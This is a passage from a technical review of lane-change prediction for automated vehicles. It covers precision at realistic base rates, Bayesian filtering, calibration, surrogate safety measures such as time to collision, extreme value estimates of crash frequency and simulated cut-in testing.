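| Average duration | 18.5 s | 10.9 s | 12.4 s |
| Average speed at the start | 1.3 m/s | 3.6 m/s | 4.7 m/s |

A driver stuck behind a crash typically starts to move over, watches one or more cars in the next lane close the gap, and waits for another gap. The driver's intention is obvious, but the moment of crossing depends on what other drivers do. If a model has learned from ordinary traffic that a drifting car soon crosses the line, it would probably predict the crossing too early, perhaps several times.

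The 79.4% figure may overstate how often followers refused to let drivers in. The researchers counted a follower as not yielding whenever a gap appeared and the driver did not use it, so the figure includes usable gaps that cautious drivers declined. It also comes from one congested site, where even ordinary lane changes began at little more than cycling speed.

Predicting whether the follower would yield reduced the model's average position error over five seconds by 15%, from 0.84 to 0.71 m. But the researchers trained every model in the comparison on lane changes around crashes, so their results don't show how badly a model trained on ordinary traffic would predict them.

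### From a balanced test to an hour of driving

Suppose a model has 95% recall and wrongly predicts a lane change in 5% of lane-keeping moments. In a test with equal numbers of lane changes and lane-keeping moments, its precision is 95%.

Suppose the model makes one decision a second on the highway, and a prediction counts as correct if a lane change begins within three seconds. The trips that Zhao and colleagues used had about 12 lane changes an hour, so the model should predict a change in 36 seconds of each hour and no change in the other 3,564. It gets about 34 of the 36 right, but it also wrongly predicts a change in 178 of the other seconds. This means 34 of its 212 predictions of a lane change are correct, a precision of 16%.

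The false-positive rate has to be very low before most predictions are right:

| False-positive rate | False positive seconds per hour | Precision at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 178 | 16% |
| 1% | 36 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 4 | 91% |

These figures are for one driver. An automated vehicle that watches six neighbours would get six times as many false positive seconds.

By the same arithmetic, a model with high published precision on a balanced test can have much lower precision in continuous driving, where lane changes are rarer. The best filtered model of Kılınç and colleagues had almost 99% precision for lane changes within four seconds, on a test with about 160 examples of each manoeuvre. It detected about 93% of lane changes and misclassified 1.7% of lane-keeping examples. At 12 lane changes an hour, those rates would give a precision of about 42%. This estimate is rough, because the 1.7%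 corresponds to only about eight errors over three rounds of testing. If the true error rate were half that, precision would be about 60%, and if it were double, about 27%.

For their tests of early warning, the same researchers set a stricter-sounding limit, allowing the model a false alarm on at most 5% of lane-keeping tracks. A car stays in view for about 14 seconds in the highD recordings, so this limit allows roughly one false alarm every 280 seconds, or 13 an hour for each vehicle watched, which is about as many as there are real lane changes.

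### What smoothing repairs and what it costs

Many false positives last only a moment, so a system can avoid some false warnings by waiting for several positive decisions in a row. If the system in the example above required three in a row and its errors were independent, false warnings would fall from 178 an hour to fewer than one, but recall would drop to 86%. The warning could also come only in the last of the three seconds, two seconds later than before.

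Real errors are not independent. If a car drifts towards the line for three seconds and then returns, the model can make a false prediction in each of those seconds, and smoothing does not remove these errors.

Kılınç and colleagues use a less rigid method, a recursive Bayesian filter. At each frame it first allows for the chance that the intention has changed since the previous frame, then weighs the new observation:

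new probability of a manoeuvre ∝ likelihood of the current frame under that manoeuvre × Σ (old probability of each manoeuvre × chance of switching from it)

The filter sums over all three manoeuvres and rescales the results to add up to one. The probabilities of switching between manoeuvres come from the recordings. The likelihood comes from either a statistical model of typical observations for each manoeuvre or boosted trees.

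A simplified example has only two possibilities, a lane change and lane keeping, with a 1% chance per frame of switching either way. If the probability of a lane change is 5%, a frame that is four times as likely before a lane change as during lane keeping raises it to 20%. A second such frame raises it to 51%, while a frame that is four times as likely during lane keeping would instead lower it to 6%. If each frame were only 1.2 times as likely before a lane change, the probability would take 13 frames to rise from 5% to above 50%, or about half a second at 25 frames a second. The filter therefore adds little delay when the evidence is strong and more when it is weak, as it usually is several seconds before a lane change.

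On highD, the filter with boosted trees had similar accuracy to boosted trees that received several frames at once, but switched between predictions about a third less often. Extending the filter's memory from nothing to the vehicle's whole track lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

The researchers counted how many lane changes each model predicted at least a given time before the crossing, but did not report the delay in seconds. When a single frame above the warning threshold counted as a prediction, the trees with several frames predicted more lane changes at long lead times. When the prediction had to stay above the threshold until the crossing, as it must for a planner that starts braking on it, the filter predicted more at lead times of up to about three seconds.

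The researchers tested the filter's robustness to missing data, but not to noisy measurements. They removed information about neighbouring vehicles at random, either frame by frame or in bursts averaging one second. When 80% of it was missing and the boosted trees reused the last known values, accuracy averaged over the three manoeuvres fell only from 94.5% to 94.1%. The drop was probably small because the model relies heavily on the target vehicle's own motion, which remained available. When the data on that motion was missing too, the accuracy of the version with the statistical model fell to about 65%, and a memory of 3.2 seconds or more brought it back to around 85%.

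These tests don't cover a sensor that reports a wrong position. The filter could make a persistent position error worse because it treats each frame as new evidence, an assumption the researchers acknowledge holds only approximately. Consecutive frames are only 0.04 seconds apart and nearly identical, so one misleading measurement can count many times and push the probability towards 0 or 1.

### Measuring calibration

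The usual measure of calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort predictions into bins by their stated probability and compare the average probability in each bin with the share of lane changes that happened:

ECE = Σ (share of predictions in the bin × |average stated probability − observed frequency|)

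A model might predict a 20% chance of a lane change in half of all cases and an 80% chance in the other half. If drivers then change lanes in 30% of the first half and 76% of the second, the model's expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.04, or 0.07.

Kılınç and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.056 for their filter with boosted trees. Applying isotonic regression lowered it to 0.022 without reducing accuracy. This method uses separate data to fit a rising step function that maps predicted probabilities to observed frequencies. Another method, the Venn–ABERS predictor, gives a range instead of a single probability. Its ECE was 0.034, and its ranges averaged about three percentage points wide.

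A low ECE can hide large errors in the middle of the scale, because most predictions are close to 0 or 1. Before correction, lane changes that the model gave a probability of 20% to 40% happened considerably more often than that. The test was also small, with about 480 examples in ten bins of equal size, so even a perfectly calibrated model would typically be off by about six points in a bin near 50%.

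The larger problem is that two-thirds of those examples preceded a lane change. If a driver changes lanes 12 times an hour and the prediction window is four seconds, a predicted probability of 90% that was calibrated on the balanced test would correspond to a true probability of about 6%. Researchers therefore need to calibrate and test models on continuous driving, or correct for the difference in how often lane changes occur.

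Shi, Wang and colleagues used "threshold calibration", which means choosing separate cut-offs for predicting left and right lane changes. They did this after adding synthetic examples of lane changes to the training data and giving errors on them more weight. Together these steps raised macro-F1 on highD by an average of 24 points. Better cut-offs improve the model's decisions, but unlike probability calibration, they don't make its probabilities match observed frequencies.

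### Recognising unfamiliar traffic

Calibration holds only for traffic like that in the calibration data. Kılınç and colleagues cite research in which lane-change networks with a softmax output assigned high probabilities to their predictions on inputs unlike their training data. The softmax probabilities for the three manoeuvres always add up to 100%, so they cannot show that a situation is new.

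One common remedy is to train several networks separately and treat disagreement between them as a warning. Another is to run one network repeatedly with random parts switched off and measure how much its predictions vary. Both can fail if all the versions make the same mistake.

When the Bayesian filter uses the statistical model, its three results before rescaling add up to a measure of how probable the observation is under any manoeuvre. A very low total suggests unfamiliar traffic and could serve as a warning, but the rescaling discards the total, and Kılınç and colleagues did not test this use. The version with boosted trees never computes the total, because trees estimate only which manoeuvre is most likely.

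The recordings for such a test exist. Researchers could train a detector on German highway traffic, run it on Hong Kong traffic and on lane changes around crashes, and count how often it warned before the model made an error. They would also have to count unnecessary warnings on ordinary German traffic, since a detector that warned constantly would leave the automated vehicle with no usable predictions.

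### Causes and correlates

A model may also lose accuracy in new traffic because it relies on a pattern that happened to accompany lane changes in the training data. Manzour and colleagues tried to separate such patterns from the causes of lane changes.

The researchers converted highD measurements into 47 variables, such as a "critical" time to collision or a "very close" vehicle ahead. They ruled out impossible influences between these variables, then used a program called DECI (Deep End-to-end Causal Inference) to learn a diagram of which variables influence which. For instance, a future lane change cannot affect the current gap, and time to collision cannot cause the relative speed from which it is calculated.

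The diagram distinguishes two situations that a list of important inputs doesn't separate. In the first, a high closing speed may lead to a lane change by shortening the time to collision. In the second, heavy traffic may both shorten the time to collision and affect lane changes directly, so the program estimates the effect of time to collision by comparing moments with the same traffic density.

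The researchers then changed one variable in the model at a time. Changing the time to collision with the vehicle ahead from "diverging fast" to "critical" raised the probability of a lane change by 45 percentage points. Changing the car's sideways motion from "centred" to "moving right" raised it by 50 points. A car moving right has often already begun its lane change, so a variable can affect the prediction of such a model without being a reason for the manoeuvre.

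In the most informative experiment, the researchers retrained the model on the five seconds before the car began to move sideways, instead of the five seconds before it reached the lane line. The effects of sideways speed and acceleration fell from between 0.4 and 0.6 to below 0.1. Macro-F1 in the last second fell from 96.3% to 78.5%, and removing both variables then lowered it only to 78.1%. Much of the score close to the crossing therefore came from detecting movement that had already started.

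The 78.5% score also needs caution. It was still 78.0% between four and five seconds before the movement and 71.6% between seven and eight. This slow decline suggests that the model mostly recognises situations in which drivers tend to change lanes, rather than the moment they decide to. The balanced test makes it easier to score well this way. On a road with two lanes in each direction, a rule that always predicted a move into the other lane would be right two-thirds of the time, with a macro-F1 of about 53%, without using any information about traffic.

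Manzour and colleagues also checked whether their estimated effects were stable. Replacing a variable with random values reduced its effect to almost zero, while adding a random extra cause or using only 80% of the data barely changed the estimates. They state that passing these checks does not prove causation. Adding a random cause is a weak test because that cause has no connection to the traffic or the manoeuvre. A driver's plan to take the next exit, for example, could affect both speed and lane choice, but the recordings do not show it.

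A harder test would be to try the model on different traffic. If it relies on the reasons drivers change lanes, it should lose less accuracy than an ordinary network when moved between Germany and Hong Kong. Manzour and colleagues list other datasets as future work.

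## Predicting the risk of a collision

Most lane changes are harmless, so a model that predicts them correctly still has to estimate which ones could end in a collision. Researchers seldom train such models on actual crashes, because recordings of ordinary traffic contain almost none. Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026) report in *From Lagging to Leading* that controlled-access highways average about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million vehicle miles in Virginia and 5.1 in California. The vehicles in highD, the German drone recordings, covered about 28,000 miles on camera. At the American rates, that distance would produce 0.06 to 0.14 crashes. If 9%, the upper limit calculated earlier from NHTSA's figures, of crashes involved a lane change, researchers would need roughly 80 to 190 data sets of that size to record one lane-change crash.

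Mahajan, Katrakazas and Antoniou (2022) also write, in *Crash Risk Estimation Due to Lane Changing*, that the lack of large, detailed sets of driving or accident data holds back research on drivers and manoeuvres. Most researchers therefore use surrogate safety measures, which are quantities computed from ordinary traffic that stand in for rare crashes.

### Time to collision, required deceleration and time gap

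Suppose a car travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) moves into the left lane, where another car is 30 m behind it. Three common measures describe the danger:

time to collision (TTC) = gap / closing speed

required deceleration = closing speed² / (2 × gap)

time gap = gap / follower's speed

| Follower's speed | Closing speed | TTC | Required deceleration | Time gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m/s | 5 m/s | 6 s | 0.42 m/s² | 1.0 s |
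| 40 m/s | 15 m/s | 2 s | 3.75 m/s² | 0.75 s |

Tripling the closing speed cuts the TTC to a third but makes the required deceleration nine times as large. The formula also assumes that the follower brakes at once. If the driver takes one second to react, the gap shrinks to 25 m in the slower case, which raises the required deceleration to 0.5 m/s², and to 15 m in the faster one, which raises it to 7.5 m/s². Kruber, Wurst and colleagues (2019) analysed 110,381 vehicles from highD in *Highway traffic data*, and the hardest braking by any vehicle was 6.3 m/s².

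A test-track experiment that Kruber and colleagues cite came close to the faster case. Sixty-four distracted drivers travelling at 55 km/h received a warning 2.1 s, or about 33 m, before a collision. Only a quarter avoided it, although all of them could swerve as well as brake.

TTC assumes that both vehicles keep their current speeds, so it is finite only when the follower is faster. If two cars are travelling at 30 m/s, 15 m apart, the TTC is infinite and the required deceleration is zero, but the time gap is only half a second. If the leader brakes to a stop and the follower brakes equally hard one second later, the follower needs 30 m more than the leader to stop. It has only 15 m, so it hits the leader.

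In *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk*, Laughter (2026) found that the follower was no faster than the leader in 51% of 745,540 car-following frames from an expressway in Nanjing. Laughter's alternative measure assumes that the leader suddenly brakes at 6 m/s² and the follower reacts after one second. Under those assumptions, the cars would collide in 14.7% of all frames. This figure describes how exposed the followers were to sudden braking. It is far higher than the chance of a crash because leaders seldom brake that hard without warning.

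Lane changes add another difficulty because ordinary TTC applies only to vehicles in the same lane, and the two vehicles start in different lanes. Zhang, Zou and Wu (2021), in *V2V Spatiotemporal Interactive Pattern Recognition and Risk Analysis in Lane Changes*, also compute a TTC for vehicles whose paths cross, by checking whether both would reach the same point at the same time, along the road and across it. For each stretch of a lane change, they average the lowest TTCs of three pairs of vehicles. This average can hide a dangerous pair. For example, if the lowest TTCs are 2, 20 and 20 seconds, the average is 14 seconds, which looks safe.

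Researchers also disagree about how low a TTC has to be to count as dangerous. Laughter lists thresholds of 1.25, 1.5 and 4 seconds from earlier work. The choice greatly changes how many vehicles are counted as in danger. In highD, Kruber and colleagues counted 2,145 vehicles whose TTC fell to 4 seconds or less, 311 whose TTC fell to 2 seconds or less and 47 whose TTC fell to 1 second or less.

### Combining the lane change with the conflict

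A risk estimate for a lane change that has not yet happened needs two probabilities. If a model gives a car an 80% chance of moving left, and such a move would lead to a conflict (for instance, a TTC below some threshold) 5% of the time, then:

P(lane change and conflict) = 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04

A planner would also add the risk of a conflict when the car stays in its lane. The probability of a lane change and the probability of a conflict during that change have to describe the same scene. Drivers avoid moving into gaps that look dangerous, so the average conflict rate of completed lane changes may be too low for a car whose driver has not noticed the vehicle behind. The result also depends on calibration. If cars given an 80% probability of changing lanes do so only 20% of the time, the true risk is 0.01.

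Wang, Alonso-Mora and Wang (2022) add severity to this calculation in *Probabilistic Risk Metric for Highway Driving Leveraging Multi-Modal Trajectory Predictions*. One LSTM-based network predicts the probability of each manoeuvre by a neighbouring vehicle, and another predicts where the vehicle would be under each. At every moment in the next three seconds, the researchers compute:

risk = Σ (probability of the manoeuvre × probability of a collision under it × severity)

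They sum over left change, right change and lane keeping, and use the highest value in the three seconds. Severity is an energy in joules:

severity = ½ × M × β² × (speed difference)²

Here M is the mass of the car at risk and β is the other vehicle's share of the combined mass. For two 1,500 kg cars, a collision at 5 m/s has a severity of about 4,700 J and one at 15 m/s about 42,000 J. With the researchers' warning threshold of 100 J, the system would issue a warning once the probability of a collision reached about 2% at the lower speed, or about 0.24% at the higher speed.

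The researchers tested the metric on 400 simulated cut-ins. In each, a car 15 m ahead in the left lane moved into the lane of the car under study, and neither driver reacted. The speeds of the two cars varied between 20 and 39 m/s, and 85 of the cut-ins ended in a crash.

| Measure | Threshold | Crashes missed | Average warning before a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 3 s | 48 | 1.31 s |
| Earlier risk metric, without lane-change prediction | 50 J | 0 | 2.49 s |
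| Wang and colleagues' metric | 100 J | 0 | 3.43 s |

The extra second of warning over the earlier metric is the most useful result, because it suggests what predicting the manoeuvre can add. The perfect classification is weaker evidence, partly because the researchers chose each threshold on the same 400 cases they used to test it. A rule using only the difference in speed would also have classified every case correctly, since the cars crashed whenever the rear car was between 1 and 5 m/s faster, and at higher closing speeds the rear car had already passed before the other moved over. TTC did badly largely because the researchers computed it only once both cars were in the same lane, which a method like that of Zhang and colleagues would avoid.

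Wang and colleagues examined one real cut-in from highD in detail. The calculated collision probability was close to zero, but the driver behind braked throughout. The researchers attributed this to the driver's subjective sense of risk and added uncertainty to the other car's predicted position. With an added standard deviation of 20 m along the road, the metric stayed above zero for the whole manoeuvre. One example can't confirm that explanation, because the researchers could vary the added uncertainty until the metric matched the braking.

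*Connected multi-vehicle crash risk assessment considering probability and intensity* (Jia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also combines predicted paths, collision probability and crash intensity. Its model is for vehicles that exchange data by radio.

### Models that learn both predictions

A single network can learn to predict both a lane change and its collision risk. *Predicting lane change maneuver and associated collision risks based on multi-task learning* (2025), published in *Accident Analysis and Prevention*, uses a convolutional network to extract features of the surrounding traffic. From these shared features, one LSTM estimates the probability of a lane change and the time remaining until it, and another estimates the risk level. Multi-task learning is meant to use the overlap between the tasks. The gap to a car behind, for example, is relevant to both predictions, so what the network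 learns for one can help with the other.

On the highD dataset, the model predicted about 95% of lane changes 3.6 s before the vehicle crossed the line, and almost all of them within the last two seconds. Its recall for high-risk lane changes was 80%. All of these figures are recall, which doesn't measure false alarms.

The same work found that the main risks differ by direction. In left lane changes, they came from the vehicle ahead in the old lane and the vehicle behind in the new one. In right lane changes, they came from the vehicles ahead and behind in the old lane. This fits the German practice of overtaking on the left, where faster cars come up from behind.

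Li, Huang and colleagues (2022) likewise pair the two predictions, using attention, in *Attention-Based Lane Change and Crash Risk Prediction Model in Highways*.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) take a different approach in *Intent-Conditioned Diffusion Trajectory Prediction for Proactive Lane-Change Risk Assessment*. They first predict a vehicle's path and then compute the risk from it. Their system works in four steps:

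1. A network observes three seconds of traffic and assigns the scene to one of 60 learned categories, most of which correspond mainly to one manoeuvre.
2. A diffusion model, which starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a plausible result, generates ten possible paths for the next five seconds.
3. At each moment along a path, the system simulates 2,000 braking events for each of up to four neighbours, the vehicles ahead and behind in the old and new lanes. The vehicle in front brakes, and the one behind responds with a randomly chosen reaction time and braking strength.
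4. The system combines the results into a lane-change risk index.

For each neighbour, the risk is the average over the 2,000 trials of a severity score, which is zero if the vehicles don't collide. Otherwise it is the square of the speed difference at impact divided by 130, so an impact at 5 m/s counts as 0.19 and one at 10 m/s as 0.77. The system takes each neighbour's highest risk over the five seconds, and the index is:

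index = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)(1 − r₄)

This index combines the likelihood of a collision with its speed, so it is not the probability of a crash. A neighbour's risk of 0.19 could mean a certain collision at 5 m/s or a 25% chance of one at 10 m/s, in both cases only if the vehicle in front brakes. The formula also treats the four risks as independent, so four neighbours with a risk of 0.1 each give an index of 0.34, above the limit of 0.30 for "high risk". The index covers only rear-end collisions, so it largely leaves out side impacts during a lane change.

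The researchers trained the system on 50 highD recordings and tested it on the other ten. For 1,500 samples of lane changes, they compared the index computed from the predicted paths with the one computed from the actual paths. The two had a correlation of 0.89 and fell into the same risk level (low, medium or high) in 87% of cases. Always choosing "low" would have been right in 68% of cases. The system gave a high rating to about 202 of the 234 samples that were high-risk by the actual paths, and to about 39 samples that were not.

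The agreement is good, with some qualifications. All 1,500 samples were real lane changes, so the test does not count warnings about vehicles that stayed in their lane. The confidence intervals treat the samples as independent, although several can come from the same manoeuvre. The average position error was 0.42 m for the best of the ten predicted paths, which a vehicle on the road could not identify in advance, and 0.98 m with a single path.

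### When a formula supplies the labels

Ma and colleagues used the same risk formula for the predicted and the actual paths. They call the comparison a consistency check against a surrogate index rather than a validation against real collisions. The same limit applies to every risk model trained on highD, because the dataset's recordings contain too few collisions to use as labels.

If researchers define high risk as a time to collision (TTC) below 3 seconds and give the model the current gap and closing speed, the model only has to learn to divide the gap by the speed. A high score then shows that the network can approximate a formula the researchers could have used directly. The task is harder and more useful if the label depends on the TTC several seconds later, because the model has to forecast how the vehicles will move. Even then, the score measures only how well the model predicts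 TTC.

A model can match its labels closely and still be bad at finding danger. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 lane changes are truly dangerous, and that a formula labels 100 as dangerous, including only 10 of those 20. A model that reproduces the formula's labels with 90% precision and 90% recall also flags 100 lane changes, 90 of which the formula labeled dangerous. If the model's errors are spread evenly, it finds about 9 of the 20 truly dangerous lane changes, and about 91 of its 100 warnings are unnecessary.

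Both kinds of error occur in real data. Kruber and colleagues found 210 vehicles in highD whose TTC had fallen to 1.75 s or less without noticeable braking. All but 24 changed lanes within the next two seconds, and many were probably pulling out to overtake a slower vehicle. Kruber and colleagues conclude that most highway scenes that look critical by TTC or time gap alone are normal driving. This is a particular problem for a lane-change model, because the label can mark a skilled, uneventful overtaking manoeuvre as dangerous. A TTC label also makes the opposite error when it classifies the two cars 15 m apart at equal speed as safe.

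Different measures also pick out different moments as dangerous. Laughter compared the new measure with a version of TTC that takes acceleration into account and found a rank correlation of 0.54. For the most dangerous tenth of frames by each measure, the Jaccard index was 0.21. This index is the number of frames in both groups divided by the number in at least one. For groups of equal size, an index of 0.21 means that they share about 35% of their frames and disagree about 65%, not the four-fifths that Laughter infers. A model trained on one measure would still lose much of its score if tested on the other.

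*Lane-change risk prediction model based on traffic context and driving styles* reports that information about the traffic context raised accuracy from 88.79% to 95.05%. The model predicted a risk index derived from driving styles, so the improvement shows that traffic context helps to reproduce that index, but not that it helps to predict collisions.

Drivers' own judgements are another source of labels. In *A Driver's Physiology Sensor-Based Driving Risk Prediction Method for Lane-Changing Process*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2019) had 25 people drive a 26.6 km route in Xi'an, China, wearing eye-tracking glasses and electrodes on the chest. A hidden Markov model classified each driver's state as normal or dangerous from the length of their fixations, the range of their eye movements, the variation in time between heartbeats and the car's average speed. Its results matched the drivers' perception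 of risk 90.67% of the time. These labels don't depend on time to collision (TTC), but a driver who hasn't noticed a fast car in the next lane perceives no risk from it and may show no stress.

Testing on real collisions, which highD can't provide, avoids the circularity. The review *Comprehensive Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Tools for Driver Monitoring* describes RiskNet, a network that Schoonbeek and colleagues trained on simulated collisions and tested on 4,612 frames of real collision footage from forward-facing cameras. RiskNet correctly classified 91.8% of the frames as safe or unsafe, compared with 78% for always choosing "safe". This result is only a rough guide to how well such a model would work on cut-ins, because the frames don't come specifically from lane changes and neighbouring frames of a video are much alike.

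### Near-crashes and hard braking

Surrogates would be more convincing if they correlated with real crashes. Li, Shahane and colleagues report that Guo and colleagues proposed two conditions for using near-crashes to study driver distraction. Near-crashes and crashes should have similar causes, and their frequencies should be strongly correlated. Most validation has relied on the correlation, because comparing causes requires detailed investigation of individual crashes.

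Li, Shahane and colleagues tested whether hard braking correlates with crashes on about 100,000 road segments in California and 65,000 in Virginia. They took the number of hard-braking events per mile from Android Auto, Google's software for cars, and ten years of police-reported crashes from the states. They fitted a negative binomial regression, a standard model for crash counts, that also accounted for traffic volume, type of road, number of lanes and ramps.

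Road segments with more hard braking had more crashes in both states. The coefficient on the logarithm of the braking rate was 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. Assuming natural logarithms, a segment with twice as much hard braking would have about 17% more crashes in Virginia and 1.4% more in California, other things being equal. Both results are statistically significant, but with this many segments even a very weak relationship can be. The researchers suggest that traffic, road design and driving habits may explain the difference between the states. A manufacturer could not use one state's figure to estimate crashes from hard braking in the other.

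The paper's example of a dangerous place is a stretch of freeway in the San Francisco Bay Area where drivers entering from one freeway cross the paths of others leaving for it within about 100 m. This stretch had more than 80 crashes in ten years and over 70 times the average hard-braking rate for California freeways. By the model's California coefficient, however, a hard-braking rate 70 times as high is associated with only about 9% more crashes. In the same model, segments with a ramp have about 3.5 times the crash rate of similar segments without one. Hard braking and crashes may therefore both be common at this site because so many vehicles have to change lanes in a short distance.

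The study compares stretches of road, so it supports using hard braking to find the dangerous ones. It does not show that a particular lane change with hard braking nearly ended in a crash. On controlled-access highways, the average rates imply very roughly 600 to 1,400 hard-braking events for every reported crash. The crash counts include every type of crash, and the braking data are from recent months while the crashes are from earlier years.

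The 100-Car study, a record of everyday driving that Virginia Tech made for NHTSA, used automatic triggers to help identify crashes, near-crashes and less serious incidents. One trigger was a TTC of 4 seconds or less together with braking of at least 0.5 g (4.9 m/s²). When Kruber and colleagues applied the triggers to highD, 2,145 vehicles had a TTC of 4 seconds or less, but none met this trigger. Only five met a milder version, with braking of 0.4 to 0.5 g and a gap of at most 100 feet (30 m). Requiring hard braking thus removes nearly all of the ordinary overtaking that makes TTC misleading.

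A braking trigger also selects events in which a driver noticed the danger, as Kruber and colleagues point out. In some crashes nobody brakes until it is too late. A driver who changes lanes without looking and hits a car alongside may have done nothing beforehand that would set off the trigger. Near-crashes and crashes can therefore have different causes in the cases where a warning would help most. NHTSA's analysis of 135 lane changes around Washington combined crashes with near-crashes, so its findings about where drivers looked depend on the two having similar causes.

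### Estimating crash frequency from extreme values

Extreme value theory offers a way to estimate how often crashes happen from recordings that contain none. Researchers divide the recordings into blocks, such as hours, and take the lowest TTC in each. They put a minus sign in front of these values, so that a higher number is more dangerous and a collision corresponds to zero, and fit a generalised extreme value distribution. The probability of a collision in one block is then:

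P(collision) = 1 − exp{−[1 − ξμ/σ]^(−1/ξ)}

The parameter μ sets the distribution's location, σ its spread and ξ its shape, which controls how quickly the most extreme values become rare. If ξ is negative, the values have an upper limit, and the probability of a collision is zero when that limit is below the value that represents a collision. In the invented example below, μ is −2 seconds and σ is 0.5 seconds.

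| Shape ξ | Estimated frequency of collisions |
|---|---|
| −0.15 | 1 in 450 hours |
| −0.20 | 1 in 3,125 hours |
| −0.25 | Never |

A small difference in the shape thus changes the estimate from one collision every few weeks of continuous recording to none. Researchers can't estimate the shape precisely from few blocks, and highD contains only 16.5 hours of video. They can get more blocks by treating each lane change as one, but they still need enough truly extreme cases to fit the tail of the distribution.

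The method also assumes that the extreme values come from events that were heading towards a crash. Kruber and colleagues checked the 36 vehicles in highD with a TTC of 0.8 s or less. Five were tracking errors, and in two cases a vehicle from the next lane had strayed partly across the line. The other 29 occurred during lane changes, when the two vehicles' paths often no longer overlapped. Before making an estimate, researchers have to remove these successful manoeuvres, which would otherwise count as the closest approaches to a collision. Laughter also points out that a car following closely at the same speed as its leader is not in a conflict, so it never enters the extreme values, although it could crash seconds later.

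Unlike risk labels, extreme value estimates give researchers a number they can compare with crash records. If the estimate for a stretch of highway is two lane-change crashes a year and the police record ten, something is wrong with the measure, the fitted distribution or the sample. Agreement would support the estimated total for that road but would not show that a model had identified the lane changes most likely to end in a crash.

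## Simulated cut-ins built from real driving

An automated vehicle can predict a cut-in correctly and still crash, because the outcome also depends on how it responds and on what other drivers do next. To study this, researchers take lane changes from recorded traffic, put a simulated automated vehicle in their path, and count the collisions.

### Predictions and the planners that use them

In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) connected several prediction networks to two planners, programs that choose the car's path and speed. They ran each combination through the same 50 scenes from nuPlan, a large collection of recorded driving. The scenes included lane changes, merges, junctions and pedestrian crossings. The simpler planner considers only the most probable path of each neighbouring vehicle. The other, a contingency planner, prepares for several possible paths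 and delays choosing between its plans. The table gives the share of scenes in which the car caused a collision.

| Source of the predictions | Simple planner | Contingency planner |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded future (perfect prediction) | 12% | 2% |
| Large network | 12% | 8% |
| Same design with 86% fewer parameters | 16% | 2% |
| Simple motion formulas | 18% | 4% |

Even with perfect predictions, the simple planner collided in six of the 50 scenes, so better prediction could not have prevented those collisions. The contingency planner had fewer collisions with every predictor. The differences between predictors are less certain because, with only 50 scenes, a collision rate of 8% is four collisions and 2% is one.

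The simple planner scored lowest overall with the two networks whose predictions changed most from one moment to the next. In one example, such changes made the car drive jerkily. Prediction errors were larger in the 50 scenes than in ordinary driving. The large network's average position error, for the best of six predicted paths, was 0.94 m in these scenes, compared with 0.64 m on nuPlan's general test data.

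A test is "open-loop" if the system's output doesn't affect the scene, and "closed-loop" if the car moves as the system decides and the scene continues from there. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares published results for eight complete driving systems on one benchmark of each kind. The overall open-loop score ranked the systems much as closed-loop driving did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The collision part of the score had a correlation of only 0.45, which could easily be chance with eight systems.

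### Replayed traffic and traffic that responds

The simplest closed-loop test replays the recorded traffic around the tested car. Bouzidi and colleagues chose replay to test every predictor in identical traffic. Replay becomes unrealistic once the tested car drives differently from the recorded one. If the tested car brakes earlier, the car behind keeps to its recorded path and may hit it, although a real driver would have slowed down.

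Replay can also remove the danger a scene was meant to include. *Toward a Full-Stack Co-Simulation Platform for Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes a recorded cut-in that began 7 m ahead of the car behind. When the researchers ran the scene with Apollo, an automated driving system, Apollo detected the other vehicle and slowed down, and the gap was about 36 m when the cut-in began. *The ConScenD Dataset* (Tenbrock, König and colleagues, 2021) instead starts each simulated cut-in when the gap reaches its recorded value, so the cut-in stays close even if the tested car has changed speed.

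*iPad* (2025), which presents a driving network of the same name, gives some evidence that testing against replayed traffic can be misleading. The researchers tested 20 saved versions of each of two variants. Versions with better collision scores against replayed traffic tended to do worse in closed-loop driving. The researchers suggest this is because replayed drivers, unlike real ones, do not react. The evidence is limited because all the versions come from one system at different stages of training.

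The alternative is to let the other vehicles respond, usually according to a formula. One common formula, the intelligent driver model, sets a vehicle's acceleration from its speed, the gap ahead and the closing speed. Such a formula can make traffic unrealistically safe. When Laughter simulated a leader braking in front of a follower that used the model's default settings, the two never collided, because the default follower keeps a very large gap. Laughter then varied the settings from timid to aggressive, which produced 700 scenarios and 4,200 braking events with more realistic gaps.

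Simulated drivers who always make room would be equally unrealistic. In Chen and colleagues' footage of a merging section in Nanjing, at least one follower did not yield in about a fifth of ordinary discretionary lane changes. A simulation without drivers who refuse to yield would leave out many of the cut-ins that are hardest to predict.

### The same car with and without a predictor

The simulated cut-in described earlier from *Decision Making and Ride Comfort Evaluation Based on Lane-Change Prediction* also shows that the choice of response matters. The reactive car does not respond to the other car until that car enters its lane. Two predictive versions treat the other car as already in the lane it is expected to enter. One then brakes, and the other moves to a free lane. The table covers the three seconds before the reactive car's collision and excludes the impact.

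| | Reactive | Predicts and brakes | Predicts and changes lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | Yes | No | No |
| Hardest braking | 6.4 m/s² | 4.4 m/s² | 0.6 m/s² |
| Typical jerk (rate of change of acceleration) | 4.7 m/s³ | 1.9 m/s³ | 0.6 m/s³ |
| Acceleration weighted for discomfort | 1.52 m/s² | 1.42 m/s² | 0.53 m/s² |

Braking early reduced the hardest braking by 31%, but it made the ride only slightly more comfortable, probably because the car braked for longer. Changing lanes made the ride much smoother. However, the lane-changing version drove on a three-lane road, while the other two versions had only two lanes, which left the car no other lane to move into.

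The figures for each version come from one representative run out of three. The reactive car was also a weak baseline, because a car that responded to sideways drift, even without a learned model, would have started braking before the other car entered the lane. The other car cut in every time, so the comparison leaves out the harm from false alarms. Braking at 4.4 m/s² for a car that stays in its lane endangers whoever is behind.

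### Accelerated evaluation

To estimate a crash rate, researchers have to simulate dangerous and harmless cut-ins in the proportions in which they occur on the road. Nearly all of them are harmless, so this takes a very large number of runs. If *p* is the probability of a crash and β is the acceptable relative error, the number needed is:

n ≥ (z² / β²) × (1 − p) / p

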